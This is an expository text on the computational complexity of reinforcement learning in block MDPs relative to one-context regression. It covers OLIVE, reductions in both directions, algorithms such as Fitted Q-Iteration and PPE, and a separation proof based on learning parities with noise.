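### One-context regression and the exact question

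The corresponding supervised problem uses the same class Φ. In one-context regression, the learner receives independent samples (x, y), where x comes from an unknown distribution D over observations and y is 0 or 1. For some decoder φ* in Φ and some unknown function f from hidden states to [0, 1],

E[y | x] = f(φ*(x)).

The learner must output a predictor R that a computer can evaluate quickly and that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

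E[(R(x) − f(φ*(x)))²] ≤ ε,

where x is a fresh draw from D. The algorithm has to succeed for every D, every φ* in Φ and every f.

In the maze, for example, y could record whether an attempt to move east succeeds. Then f is 0.9 for rooms with an eastern door and 0 for the others. An accurate predictor must separate these two groups, but it doesn't need to distinguish the rooms within a group, and it can't learn to do so from the data. If f takes the same value in every room, a constant predictor is perfect and the samples contain no information about φ*. Solving a regression problem therefore does not necessarily reveal the decoder.

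A learner needs few samples. Rohatgi and Foster note that, if running time is ignored, it can always reach a mean squared error of order (S + log(|Φ|/δ))/n with n samples. For the decision trees above, with ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to about 9,400 samples, up to a constant factor.

In a 2024 paper, Golowich and colleagues asked whether there is a class Φ for which RL in Φ-decodable block MDPs requires more computation than one-context regression over Φ. The RL algorithm has to work in every block MDP whose decoder is in Φ, whatever its hidden transitions and emission distributions. The difference in running time should also exceed any fixed polynomial in S, A, H and log |Φ|, since a reduction may itself increase running time by a polynomial factor. In the same paper, they prove a separation for a variant in which the regression algorithm has to handle only certain input distributions and labels.

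### OLIVE and the number of samples

Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm called OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) to rule out the possibility that RL is harder than regression simply because it needs far more data.

OLIVE starts with a set of candidates for the optimal action-value function q*. In a block MDP, q*(x, a) depends on x only through φ*(x), so Krishnamurthy (2022, *Lecture 12*) builds the candidates by pairing each decoder in Φ with each table of values for every hidden state and action. For a single step, the statistical complexity of this class, which plays the role of the logarithm of its size, is about S·A + log |Φ|.

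In each round, OLIVE takes the remaining candidate f that predicts the highest total reward from the start of an episode and plays its greedy policy π_f, which always chooses the action that f rates highest. If the policy earns about as much as f predicted, OLIVE returns it. Otherwise OLIVE looks for a step at which f contradicts itself. It measures this with the average Bellman error,

E(f, π, h) = E[f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1})],

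where the agent follows π before step h and then takes the greedy actions of f at steps h and h + 1. Summed over all steps with π = π_f, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the reward that f predicted minus the reward that π_f earns on average. If f overestimates by more than ε, its error at some step h must therefore exceed ε/H. OLIVE then removes every candidate whose error at step h is not close to zero when the agent follows π_f up to that step.

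The true function q* has zero error under every policy, so the algorithm never eliminates it. The highest prediction among the remaining functions is therefore at least the optimal value, and any policy whose actual value is close to this prediction is near-optimal.

The number of rounds is small because there are few hidden states. Write d^π(s) for the probability that π reaches hidden state s at step h, and g_f(s) for the average error of f starting from s. Then

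E(f, π, h) = Σ d^π(s)·g_f(s),

where the sum runs over the hidden states s. Suppose for simplicity that OLIVE can compute these averages exactly. If f has survived earlier eliminations at step h, the sum is zero for each of the policies used there. If f now fails at step h, the sum for its own policy is not zero, so the vector d of that policy cannot be a linear combination of the earlier ones. No more than S vectors of length S can be linearly independent, so at most S rounds can fail at each step. In the maze with a horizon of 20, that is at most 160 failures in total.

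In practice OLIVE has to estimate the averages from data. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that it needs at most about

M²·H³·A·log(N/δ)/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. N is the number of candidates, and M, the Bellman rank, is at most S in a block MDP. The number of episodes is therefore polynomial in S, A, H, log |Φ| and 1/ε.

### Why OLIVE is too slow

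A direct implementation of OLIVE checks every candidate, which takes time at least proportional to |Φ|. Jiang and colleagues called this the algorithm's biggest drawback. A more efficient search, such as one that uses a supervised learning oracle, might have avoided checking every candidate.

Dann and colleagues showed that no such shortcut exists unless P = NP. In each round, OLIVE has to find the value function and policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy all the constraints from earlier rounds, each of which applies to an average over many states. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even in tabular MDPs, where there are few states and the agent sees them directly, and even when the averages are known exactly. Part of the difficulty is that OLIVE has to choose values and actions jointly. Because an overestimate in one state can offset an underestimate in another,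 the algorithm also cannot solve for each state separately the way dynamic programming does.

Tabular MDPs are easy to solve by other methods, so the theorem shows a weakness of OLIVE, not that the RL problem is hard. It also implies that many kinds of oracle would not make OLIVE efficient. With few states, an ordinary program can carry out linear programming, least squares and cost-sensitive classification (choosing a policy that minimizes given costs for each action) in polynomial time. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to such oracles, it would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The same is true of one-context regression, which in a tabular MDP only requires averaging the labels for each state.

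Golowich and colleagues cite several algorithms that avoid OLIVE's search. These run in time polynomial in |Φ| and need a number of samples only polynomial in log |Φ|. Brute force is enough to achieve this in supervised learning, but achieving it in RL took considerable work. Time polynomial in |Φ| is still infeasible for a class as large as the trees above.

Some classes have structure that allows a much faster algorithm. In a decision tree of depth 3, each path from the root to a room corresponds to a conjunction of three conditions on pixels, and every image satisfies the conjunction for exactly one path. If each pair of a conjunction and an action has its own feature, equal to 1 when both apply and 0 otherwise, the transitions and rewards are linear in these features, so the maze is a linear MDP. There are about 1.3 trillion conjunctions of three conditions on 10,000 pixels, but only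 the eight in the tree matter, which gives 32 features with four actions. In 2023, Golowich and colleagues gave an algorithm that exploits this sparsity. It runs in time n^(O(log S)) on images with n pixels, compared with n^(O(S)) for the best earlier methods, and still needs only polynomially many samples in S, A, H, 1/ε and log n. The mean label in one-context regression over these trees is linear in the same conjunctions, so this class provides no evidence of a gap between the two problems.

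### Why RL is at least as hard as regression

One direction of the comparison has a short proof. Suppose a fast RL algorithm exists for Φ-decodable block MDPs. A program that has to solve a one-context regression problem over Φ can then use its samples to simulate an environment for the RL algorithm.

For each episode, the program takes a fresh sample (x, y) and shows the agent x but not y. The agent's action is a number a from an evenly spaced grid between 0 and 1. The program then moves the agent to a good state with probability 1 − (a − y)² and to a bad state otherwise. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

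Let m = f(φ*(x)) be the mean label for x. Since y is 1 with probability m and 0 with probability 1 − m, the agent reaches the good state with probability

m·(1 − (a − 1)²) + (1 − m)·(1 − a²) = 1 − (a − m)² − m(1 − m).

The last term does not depend on a, so the best action is the mean itself. For m = 0.7, the agent succeeds with probability 0.79 if it names 0.7, 0.75 if it names 0.5, and 0.70 if it names 1, the more likely label. The agent therefore earns more reward by estimating the mean accurately than by guessing the label.

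The simulated environment is a block MDP because the chance of success depends on x only through its hidden state. The program can run it without knowing φ*, f or D, but Φ must include two extra states, one for the good outcome and one for the bad, that the agent can always recognize. Rohatgi and Foster call this a regularity condition. Golowich and colleagues avoid it in a single-step version, where the program gives a reward of 1 or 0 directly instead of moving the agent to a new state.

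The policy that the RL algorithm returns assigns a number to each observation, so it is a predictor. By the formula above, its mean squared error equals the gap between its value and the value of always naming the exact mean. With A grid points spaced 1/A apart, the best policy on the grid has a mean squared error of at most 1/A², so a policy within ε of the best has a mean squared error of at most ε + 1/A². With 20 actions and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.0125. The program uses one sample per episode and does little work beyond running the RL algorithm, so regression over Φ takes at most slightly more time than RL.

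The same idea works for reward-free RL under the regularity condition. One policy in the resulting cover must reach the good state about as often as possible, and the program can find that policy by testing each one on fresh samples.

Golowich and colleagues (2023) credit an earlier version, which uses noisy parities, to Sitan Chen, Fred Koehler, Morris Yau and Moitra. The agent sees a random string of n bits and guesses whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A right guess leads to the good state with probability 2/3 and a wrong one with probability 1/3. A policy that is always right has value 2/3, so a policy within 0.1 of the best must guess correctly on at least 70 per cent of strings, which is much better than chance.

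The class contains 2ⁿ decoders, so the number of episodes OLIVE needs is only polynomial in n. But if learning parities at a noise rate of 1/3 takes time exponential in some power of n, as theorists commonly assume, then finding a good policy does too. The construction needs only two hidden states and extends to any class of functions from bit strings to {0, 1}.

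## Settings where regression is enough

Regression over Φ is no harder than RL in Φ-decodable block MDPs. The converse is known to hold in some restricted settings, including three that Golowich and colleagues worked out in 2024: episodes with a single step, datasets that already cover the environment, and deterministic transitions. In each, an agent with a one-context regression oracle can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

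### Episodes with a single step

A block MDP with a horizon of one is a contextual bandit. In each episode, the agent sees one observation, chooses one action and receives a reward. A news site faces this problem when it picks one article for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks.

Two of the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning are absent here. The observation comes before the action, so the agent's behaviour can't change which observations it sees, and their distribution is fixed, as in supervised learning. The agent also has the labels it needs, because the reward is what it needs to predict.

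The agent first plays uniformly random actions and groups the episodes by action. For each action, it runs one regression to predict the reward from the observation. The mean reward of an action depends only on the hidden state, so these are one-context regression problems. The final policy chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

This policy picks a worse action only if prediction errors make that action look at least as good as the best one. On any observation, it therefore loses at most twice the largest error among the A predictors. If each predictor has a mean squared error of at most ε, the average loss is at most 2A√ε. With four actions and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.08.

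The earlier reduction from regression to RL also works when episodes have a single step, so regression and contextual bandits are computationally equivalent. RL can therefore be harder than regression only when episodes have at least two steps.

Random play is wasteful if the rewards earned during learning count too, as they do for a news site. Regression is still enough in that case. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule called inverse gap weighting, which plays each action a other than the best-looking action â with probability

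1 / (A + γ·(f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a))),

where f̂ is the fitted reward predictor and γ controls how strongly the agent favours â. The action â gets the remaining probability. With four actions and γ = 100, an action that looks worse by 0.2 gets a probability of about 4 per cent, and one that looks worse by 0.9 gets about 1 per cent.

All these guarantees weaken as the number of actions grows. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives efficient algorithms whose guarantees do not depend on the number of actions, provided that the actions have a linear structure or the agent is measured against a smoothed, less demanding benchmark.

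### Data that cover every policy

In offline RL, the agent receives a dataset that someone else has collected and cannot run any episodes of its own. Suppose the data for step h consist of records (x, a, r, x′), which contain an observation, a uniformly random action, the reward and the next observation. Let μ_h(s) be the share of records in which x comes from hidden state s. The dataset satisfies κ-coverage if

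d_h^π(s) ≤ κ · μ_h(s)

for every policy π, hidden state s and step h, where d_h^π(s) is the probability that π is in s at step h. If κ = 8, no policy visits any room of the maze more than eight times as often as the data do.

The condition concerns hidden states, but it also holds for images. The probability of an image is the probability of its hidden state multiplied by the probability that this state emits the image. The second factor is the same for the dataset and for any policy, so it cancels in the ratio of their image probabilities. A predictor with a mean squared error of ε on the data therefore has an error of at most κε on the images that any policy produces, even if no image occurs twice.

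Fitted Q-Iteration uses such a dataset to estimate the optimal action values, working backwards from the last step. It starts with Q̂_{H+1} = 0. For h = H, H − 1, …, 1 and each action a, it takes the records with that action and gives each one the label

y = (r + max over a′ of Q̂_{h+1}(x′, a′)) / H.

The algorithm then runs a regression to predict y from x and multiplies the result by H to obtain Q̂_h(x, a). Dividing by H scales the labels to the range from 0 to 1. If the oracle accepts only binary labels, the algorithm can replace y with a random bit that is 1 with probability y. The final policy chooses the action with the highest Q̂_h at each step. The algorithm runs one regression per action and step, so the maze with four actions and 20 steps requires 80 regressions.

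In a block MDP, unlike with linear value functions, labels built from earlier estimates cannot make a regression unrealizable. For a given action, the mean reward and the distribution of x′ depend on x only through its hidden state. The mean label is therefore a function of the hidden state, however bad the estimate Q̂_{h+1} is.

The errors still add up, but they don't multiply. In an analysis that Golowich and colleagues adapt from Chen and Jiang, each regression step adds at most H√(κAε) to the typical error of the value estimates under any policy. Over H steps this comes to at most H²√(κAε), and the final policy loses at most

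2H³√(κAε)

compared with the best one. The bound is polynomial, but it is very demanding. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 20 in the maze with κ = 8, the regression error ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰.

Coverage is also a strong assumption. In a combination lock with 20 steps, random play reaches the last position in one episode out of 2¹⁹, while the correct policy always reaches it. A dataset from random play therefore has κ of at least 524,288. Data from an expert who always opens the lock don't satisfy the condition for any finite κ, because they contain no visits to the dead end.

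κ-coverage in effect means that someone has already explored the environment. An agent with a good policy cover can collect a dataset with this coverage itself, so if it also has a regression oracle, the only hard part left is finding the cover.

### Deterministic transitions

With deterministic transitions, the agent can find a policy cover through regression alone. If every episode starts in the same hidden state and each action has a fixed effect in each state, a fixed sequence of actions always ends in the same hidden state, even though the images remain random. If some policy can reach a state, then some fixed sequence reaches it every time, so one such sequence per reachable state makes a perfect policy cover.

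There are too many sequences to keep them all, and the agent cannot see which ones end in the same hidden state, but it can find out by creating its own labels. To compare two sequences, it tosses a coin in each episode to choose which one to play, then labels the resulting image 0 or 1 accordingly. It then uses the regression oracle to learn to predict the label from the image.

If the sequences end in different hidden states, the image determines the label. A perfect predictor then has zero error, so an oracle with accuracy 1/16 returns a predictor with a mean squared error of at most 1/16. If both sequences end in the same state, the image is independent of the coin toss, and no predictor can have an expected error below 1/4. The agent measures the predictor's error on fresh episodes and treats the sequences as equivalent if the error is above 1/8.

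Golowich and colleagues adapted this method from Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), an algorithm that Efroni, Misra and colleagues introduced in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). The agent keeps a list of action sequences that reach every possible state at the current step. It extends each sequence with each possible action, compares all pairs of extended sequences, and deletes the later one in each equivalent pair. The extended list reaches every state at the next step because the old list reached every possible predecessor.

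Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps and two actions, left and right, and the correct combination starts with left, then right. The agent sees only photographs of its position.

- **Step 2.** The agent compares the sequences "left" and "right", so the label is simply the action that preceded the photograph. One action led to position 2 and the other to the dead end. The predictor learns to tell them apart, and both sequences stay on the list.
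- **Step 3.** The list grows to four sequences: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Only left-right reaches position 3. The three comparisons that involve it give a small error, and the other three give an error of about 1/4. The agent keeps left-left, which leads to the dead end, and left-right.
- **Later steps.** The agent extends the two remaining sequences to four, makes six comparisons and again keeps two.

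The agent does not know which of its two sequences is the successful one, and doesn't need to until the end. It needs one regression for step 2 and six for each of the 18 steps from 3 to 20, or 109 in total. At step 20, it tries both actions after each of the two sequences. This tests four of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, and one of the four opens the lock. For other reward functions, the agent can use its list to collect data for Fitted Q-Iteration, which takes another 40 regressions.

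Each comparison also needs fresh episodes to measure the predictor's error. In this lock, Golowich and colleagues' formula gives about 1,400 episodes per comparison for a 99 per cent chance that every comparison is right. In general, the list never has more than S sequences, so there are fewer than (SA)²/2 comparisons per step.

The original version of PPE solves only one prediction problem per step, but a more complicated one. It trains a classifier to predict which of all the extended sequences produced an image, and merges two sequences if the classifier gives them nearly the same probability on average. Efroni and colleagues tested it on locks with ten actions, three hidden states per step and observations that contained irrelevant, changing noise. PPE reached the target performance at horizons of 5, 10, 20 and 40. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, was given a bonus for novelty and succeeded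 at horizons of 5 and 10, but not at 20 or 40 within 500,000 episodes.

The guarantee allows a little randomness. The probabilities of the next state may differ from those of a deterministic environment by at most 1/(4SH) in total, which is about 0.0016 for a maze with eight rooms and 20 steps. If moves in the maze succeed with probability 0.9, the difference is 0.2, which is far too large. A fixed sequence of 20 moves then goes entirely as planned in only 12 per cent of episodes, whereas a policy that recognizes the rooms can repeat a failed move.

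Du and colleagues had already relaxed the determinism assumption in a different way in 2019. Their algorithm requires any two hidden states to have noticeably different histories, meaning that the probabilities of the previous state and action, given the current state, must differ by at least a fixed amount. Deterministic environments satisfy this as strongly as possible, because each state and action together lead to only one next state. The condition fails if every move that can lead to room 3 is equally likely to lead to room 7. A label that records how the agent arrived then cannot separate the two rooms, even if they lead to very different rewards later. The algorithm also needs a somewhat stronger oracle, which predicts vectors instead of single numbers and must return a function from the class.

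### A gap between action values

Stochastic transitions are less of a problem if the best action is clearly better than the others. Let the gap Δ be the smallest positive value of v*(x) − q*(x, a), where v*(x) is the value of the best action at observation x and q*(x, a) is the value of action a. If Δ = 0.1, any estimate of q* with errors below 0.05 identifies an optimal action, so the agent does not need a more accurate estimate.

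Foster and colleagues use this in an algorithm called RegRL. Let F be a class of candidates for q*. RegRL finds a policy within ε of the best one in a number of episodes proportional to

log |F| / (ε·Δ),

multiplied by a polynomial in S, A, H and a quantity called the disagreement coefficient. For ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the factor 1/(ε·Δ) is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the usual 1/ε².

Besides a gap, this guarantee requires F to contain the average label built from any function of the next observation, which is a strong form of Bellman completeness. In a block MDP, this condition is mild. It holds if F contains every combination of a decoder in Φ and a table of values, for the same reason that Fitted Q-Iteration always gets realizable labels.

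The disagreement coefficient is a more serious restriction. It measures how often the agent meets an observation on which some function in F is far from the truth despite being accurate on average. Suppose there are K equally likely observations, and for each one F contains a function that is wrong by 1 there and correct everywhere else. Each of these functions has a mean squared error of only 1/K, but on every observation one of them is wrong by 1, so the coefficient is about K. For images, K can be enormous. By contrast, the coefficient is at most d for linear functions of d known features.

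RegRL also needs an optimization oracle, which must find the best fit in F for any weighted dataset, whereas a one-context regression algorithm is only a learning oracle. The result therefore shows that least-squares optimization over F is enough under these conditions, which is weaker than a reduction to one-context regression.

### Observations that form clusters

If images from the same hidden state look alike, the agent may be able to group them without any labels. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Using Unsupervised Learning*, assume an oracle that does this. Given enough unlabelled observations from any mixture of hidden states, the oracle returns a function f̂ that, with high probability, satisfies

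P(f̂(x) = α(s)) ≥ 1 − g,

where s is the hidden state behind x, α is an unknown renumbering of the hidden states, and the error g goes to zero as the number of observations grows. The renumbering is harmless. An agent that always calls room 3 "cluster 7" can still learn what to do there.

If the clusters were perfect, the agent could run any RL algorithm for small state spaces on the cluster numbers. But the clusters are reliable only for the kinds of images the agent has already collected. If a room accounts for 0.1 per cent of the images, the oracle can put all of that room's images in the wrong clusters and still have a small average error, and the next policy may take the agent straight to that room.

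Feng and colleagues deal with this by alternating between exploration and clustering. The RL algorithm proposes a policy. The agent runs it with the current clusters, adds the new images to its data and recomputes the clusters, repeating these steps until the clusters are accurate in the states that the policy visits. For each policy, the method uses (H + 1)·S + 1 rounds, or 169 for eight rooms (S) and 20 steps (H). The agent also stores sample images from each cluster so that it can keep the cluster numbering consistent between rounds.

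This approach makes strong assumptions about the emission distributions, but it places no conditions on the transitions and does not need Du and colleagues' assumption about different histories. If a change in lighting alters more pixels than a change of room, a clustering algorithm may well sort the images by lighting. If each image contains an encrypted room number, the images may not form visible clusters.

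An agent with accurate clusters can solve one-context regression on the same images by averaging the labels in each cluster, so clustering is at least as strong an assumption as regression on these distributions. The result shows that RL is tractable when hidden states are easy to tell apart without labels, but it doesn't reduce RL to regression.

### Algorithms that need no oracle

For some classes Φ, researchers have found algorithms that need no oracle. If Φ is small enough to list, the methods that take time polynomial in |Φ| are sufficient. For shallow decision trees, the 2023 algorithm of Golowich and colleagues runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log S)), where the exponent grows only logarithmically in S. Moitra describes the result as an RL counterpart of a classic theorem about learning decision trees from labelled examples.

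The algorithm relies on the maze being a linear MDP in which very few of the features matter. Known methods for linear MDPs need too many episodes here because they have to explore every direction in the feature space, so the number of episodes grows polynomially with the total number of features d. Identifying the k relevant features first would take too long, because the best known ways of picking exactly k features take time of order d^k.

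Selecting features approximately is faster but doesn't help either. Greedy methods can find about k/ε features that predict with error ε, but the exploration error grows with the prediction error multiplied by the number of features. This product stays at about k however small ε is.

Golowich and colleagues avoid selecting features altogether. Their algorithm builds a policy cover one step at a time, based on a greedy procedure:

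1. Mark all states as uncovered.
2. Find the policy with the highest total probability of reaching uncovered states, and add it to the cover.
3. Mark the states that this policy reaches often enough as covered.
4. Repeat until no policy has more than a small chance of reaching an uncovered state.

The agent cannot run this procedure directly because there are too many images to list and it does not know the transition probabilities. Instead, it replaces the environment with an emulator, a short list of artificial next states whose estimated transition probabilities have nearly the same effect as the real ones under every policy. It computes the emulator by convex optimization, using data collected with the policy covers for earlier steps.

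The regressions use the Lasso, a form of least squares that limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. The Lasso can predict well with a number of samples that grows only with log d, even if it puts weight on many irrelevant features. This is enough because the algorithm needs accurate predictions but doesn't have to identify the relevant features.

The method covers only trees of depth log₂ S (depth 3 for eight rooms), not lopsided trees that have S leaves but much longer branches. Classic algorithms can learn such lopsided trees from labelled examples, but only if the labels are noiseless or equally noisy at every leaf. In RL, the outcome of an action may be nearly certain in one room and random in another, so the noise differs between leaves. In 2023, no algorithm was known for regression on these trees with uneven noise, and any efficient RL algorithm for them would have to solve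 that problem.

Even for shallow trees, a polynomial-time algorithm may be hard to find. Golowich and colleagues point out that it would improve on the best time bound known in 2023 for learning parities of log₂ S bits from noisy labels, which was also n^(O(log S)).

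## A separation based on noisy parities

In 2024, Golowich and colleagues proved that reward-free RL can take more computation than regression. In the environments they constructed, both problems amount to finding a hidden parity function from noisy labels, but an RL agent gets much noisier labels than a regression algorithm does. The proof therefore depends on how quickly parities become harder to learn as the noise increases.

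### Learning Parities with Noise

In Learning Parities with Noise (LPN), the learner has to find a secret string k of n bits. Each sample contains a uniformly random string u of n bits and a label

z = ⟨u, k⟩ + e,

where e is a random noise bit and all sums are modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The term ⟨u, k⟩ is the parity of u over the positions where k has a one. For k = 0110 and u = 1100, it is 1.

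A bit has bias δ if it is 0 with probability 1/2 + δ. If the noise has bias 0.01, 51 per cent of the labels are correct.

Adding two samples produces a third, with string u₁ + u₂ and noise e₁ + e₂. The new sample is noisier. If the two noise bits are independent and have biases δ₁ and δ₂, their sum is 0 when both are 0 or both are 1, which has probability

(1/2 + δ₁)(1/2 + δ₂) + (1/2 − δ₁)(1/2 − δ₂) = 1/2 + 2δ₁δ₂.

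The sum therefore has bias 2δ₁δ₂. Two samples with bias 0.01 add up to one with bias 0.0002.

Exhaustive search over all secrets needs n/δ² samples and n·2ⁿ/δ² steps, up to constant factors. A faster algorithm, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003, looks for small sets of samples whose strings add up to a string with a single 1. If that 1 is in position j, the labels add up to the j-th bit of the secret plus noise, and a majority vote over many such sets reveals the bit.

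This method works poorly when the labels are very noisy. As *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains, the sum of t labels has a correlation of only (2δ)ᵗ with the secret bit. If a third of the labels are wrong, so that δ = 1/6, a sum of eight labels has a correlation of 1/6,561. If δ = 0.01, the correlation is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

At any fixed noise rate, the algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)). If the bias is as small as 2^(−n/log log n), the best bound Golowich and colleagues could cite in 2024 was 2^(O(n/log log log n)). They assume that, for any constant c, no algorithm running in time 2^(cn/log log n) finds the secret with probability at least 1/2 at this bias.

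Exhaustive search can find the secret from 2^(O(n/log log n)) samples, so the assumption means that the running time, but not the number of samples, has to grow faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. The assumption concerns only the limit of very large n. For n = 65,536, log log n is 4 in base 2, so the bias would be 2^(−16,384).

### Evidence for the assumption up to late 2026

In *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi note that no polynomial-time algorithm for LPN is known, even when the share of wrong labels is only of order (log n)²/n. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes and hash functions on the assumption that LPN is hard. Much less work has studied labels that are almost pure noise, although Blum, Kalai and Wasserman listed better noise tolerance as an open problem.

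No work published by early December 2026 appears to give a faster algorithm at the noise level in the assumption. Some 2026 results support the hardness of LPN in other ranges. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) derives hardness at noise rates such as n^(−0.1) and n^(−0.5) from a worst-case assumption. Hardness at low noise implies hardness at high noise, because flipping more labels at random turns low-noise samples into high-noise ones, but the separation needs a much stronger lower bound on running time. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, study when LPN remains hard for algorithms that need only succeed rarely.

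Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported in October that OpenAI's models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability. Two of the lower bounds for linear value functions, those of Liu and others and of Karimi and Tan for softmax policies, assume the randomized version of this hypothesis. That version is stronger and therefore also false, so these two bounds have lost their basis. The results that assume only NP ≠ RP or P ≠ NP still stand.

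The separation for noisy parities does not use the exponential time hypothesis. A faster satisfiability algorithm would not directly break LPN at this noise level, because a formula that encodes the samples needs extra variables for each one, and there are exponentially many samples.

At the end of November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice-based cryptography that its model Claude found. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the attack needs far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three accompanying papers support the security of lattice-based systems. These systems rely on a relative of LPN that uses small errors modulo a larger number. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) studies quantum methods for LPN itself but does not claim that they compete with existing methods.

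### A warm-up with two steps

Golowich and colleagues first prove a simpler separation in an environment with two steps. The hidden state is a random bit b. The agent chooses an action a of 0 or 1, and the next hidden bit is b + a modulo 2. Under any fixed action, the next hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a regression algorithm can learn nothing from next observations labelled with the action. But an agent that can decode b can always reach 0 by playing a = b.

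The observation of a hidden bit b has three parts:

(u, ⟨u, k⟩ + e + b, Enc(b)).

The first two parts form an LPN sample whose label is masked by b, and the noise e has bias δ. The third part is an encryption of b under the key k, so the observation determines the hidden bit. The class Φ contains one decoder for each of the 2ⁿ possible keys.

Take δ = 0.01 and a regression problem in which both hidden bits are equally common. Suppose the label y agrees with the hidden bit in 75 per cent of samples, so that b + y has bias 0.25. The learner adds y to the masked parity and gets

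⟨u, k⟩ + e + (b + y).

This is an ordinary LPN sample whose noise has bias 2 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.005. After solving LPN, the learner uses k to decrypt the observations and averages the labels for each hidden bit. If the labels have almost no correlation with b, a constant predictor is accurate. The learner can compute both predictors and keep the one that does better on fresh samples, so it doesn't need to know which case it is in.

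An RL agent has no such label. It gets two observations per episode, with hidden bits b and b + a, and each masked parity looks like a fair coin toss. Adding the two masked parities and the known action a cancels b and leaves

⟨u₁ + u₂, k⟩ + e₁ + e₂.

The noise in the agent's labels now has bias 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002, so they are right 50.02 per cent of the time. The regression learner's labels have bias 0.005 and are right 50.5 per cent of the time. Exhaustive search needs a number of samples proportional to 1/bias², so the agent needs (0.005/0.0002)² = 625 times as many as the regression learner.

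### Simulating an episode from one sample

This comparison assumes that the agent can do nothing better than add its two observations. To prove it, Golowich and colleagues reduce LPN with bias 2δ² to RL. A program that has to solve LPN uses each sample (u, z) to simulate one episode:

1. It draws a random string u′ and a random bit z′, and shows the agent (u′, z′) as the first two parts of an observation.
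2. It waits for the agent's action a.
3. It shows the agent (u′ + u, z′ + z + a) as the first two parts of the next observation.

The simulated observations have exactly the same joint distribution as those in a real episode. In a real episode, the first masked parity is also a fair coin toss, because b is random. The two masked parities add up to a noisy parity of u₁ + u₂ plus the action, with noise of bias 2δ², and the sample (u, z) supplies this noisy parity. The program doesn't need the value of b, or the agent's action in advance, so one fixed sample works for every policy.

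The encryption Enc(b) consists of N further LPN samples with noise of bias 2δ², whose labels are all masked by the same bit b. Someone who knows k can find b by subtracting the parity from each label and taking a majority vote. The full construction uses N = 3n/δ⁴ samples, which is 30 billion for n = 100 and δ = 0.01. The vote still has an exponentially small chance of being wrong, so the formal definition excludes the observations that would decode incorrectly.

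The program has to produce these encryptions without knowing b, and b is not independent of the parts it has already generated. It can do so because LPN allows it to mask a label with a bit that it cannot compute. Suppose that the mask is α + ⟨β, k⟩ for a known bit α and a known string β. The program replaces (u, z) with (u + β, z + α). Since

z + α = ⟨u + β, k⟩ + e + (α + ⟨β, k⟩),

the new label has the required mask. The program chooses α and β at random in such a way that the mask has the correct distribution given the rest of the episode. Cryptographers had earlier used the same trick to encrypt messages that depend on the secret key.

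In the warm-up, the RL algorithm must find a (1, 1/4)-policy cover, which has to contain a policy that reaches hidden bit 0 with probability at least 3/4. Such a policy plays a = b on at least 75 per cent of first observations, so its actions are labels with a bias of at least 0.25. The program adds these labels to the masked parities and obtains LPN samples with bias 0.005, from which an algorithm for the easier problem can find the solution. If RL took no more computation than regression, LPN with bias 0.0002 would therefore take little more computation than LPN with bias 0.005.

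### Why stronger encryption does not work

A separation requires regression to be easier than RL. Encrypting the hidden states with a stronger scheme would make RL hard, but it would also make regression intractable, because a good private-key scheme is designed to leave no useful algorithm for breaking it, with or without labels.

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message of their choice. An agent could therefore produce its own observations of two hidden states, label them correctly and run regression on them. If regression worked, the predictor would also decode real observations. The agent could then treat the environment as a small MDP, so RL would be about as easy as regression.

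Fully homomorphic encryption allows arbitrary computations on encrypted data, so a simulator could use it to update a hidden state without decrypting it. But it has the same weakness as public-key encryption, and its ciphertexts also depend on the computations that produced them, whereas an observation in a block MDP may depend only on the current hidden state.

LPN avoids both problems. The simulator can add a known bit to a masked label, which is all it needs for the bit-addition environment, but it cannot produce an observation of a hidden state it chooses. Some algorithms for LPN are also faster than exhaustive search, so regression is not hopeless.

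### Longer episodes

The warm-up separates regression only from the strong version of reward-free RL. Random play reaches each hidden bit half the time, which is enough for a cover that may lose a constant factor. The full theorem allows an (α, 1/4)-policy cover in which α shrinks polynomially with the size of the hidden environment, so episodes must be long enough for random play to fail.

The full proof uses a counter MDP, in which the environment draws a new random bit at each step and the agent tries to guess it. The hidden state consists of the current bit and the number of correct guesses so far. All fixed sequences of guesses do equally well, while an agent that can decode the observations always guesses correctly.

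With a horizon of 20, random play has a 1/2²⁰ probability of reaching the final state that has 19 correct guesses and a current bit of 0. A policy that decodes every bit reaches it half the time. For α = 1/100, the policies in a cover must reach this state with an average probability of at least 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.0025, which is about 2,600 times the probability under random play, so finding such a cover requires substantial progress in decoding.

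At step h, an observation has h rows, each similar to an observation in the warm-up. One row contains the current bit, and the other h − 1, in random order, record whether each earlier guess was right. Someone with the key can therefore count the correct guesses but not tell when they occurred, as the definition of a block MDP requires.

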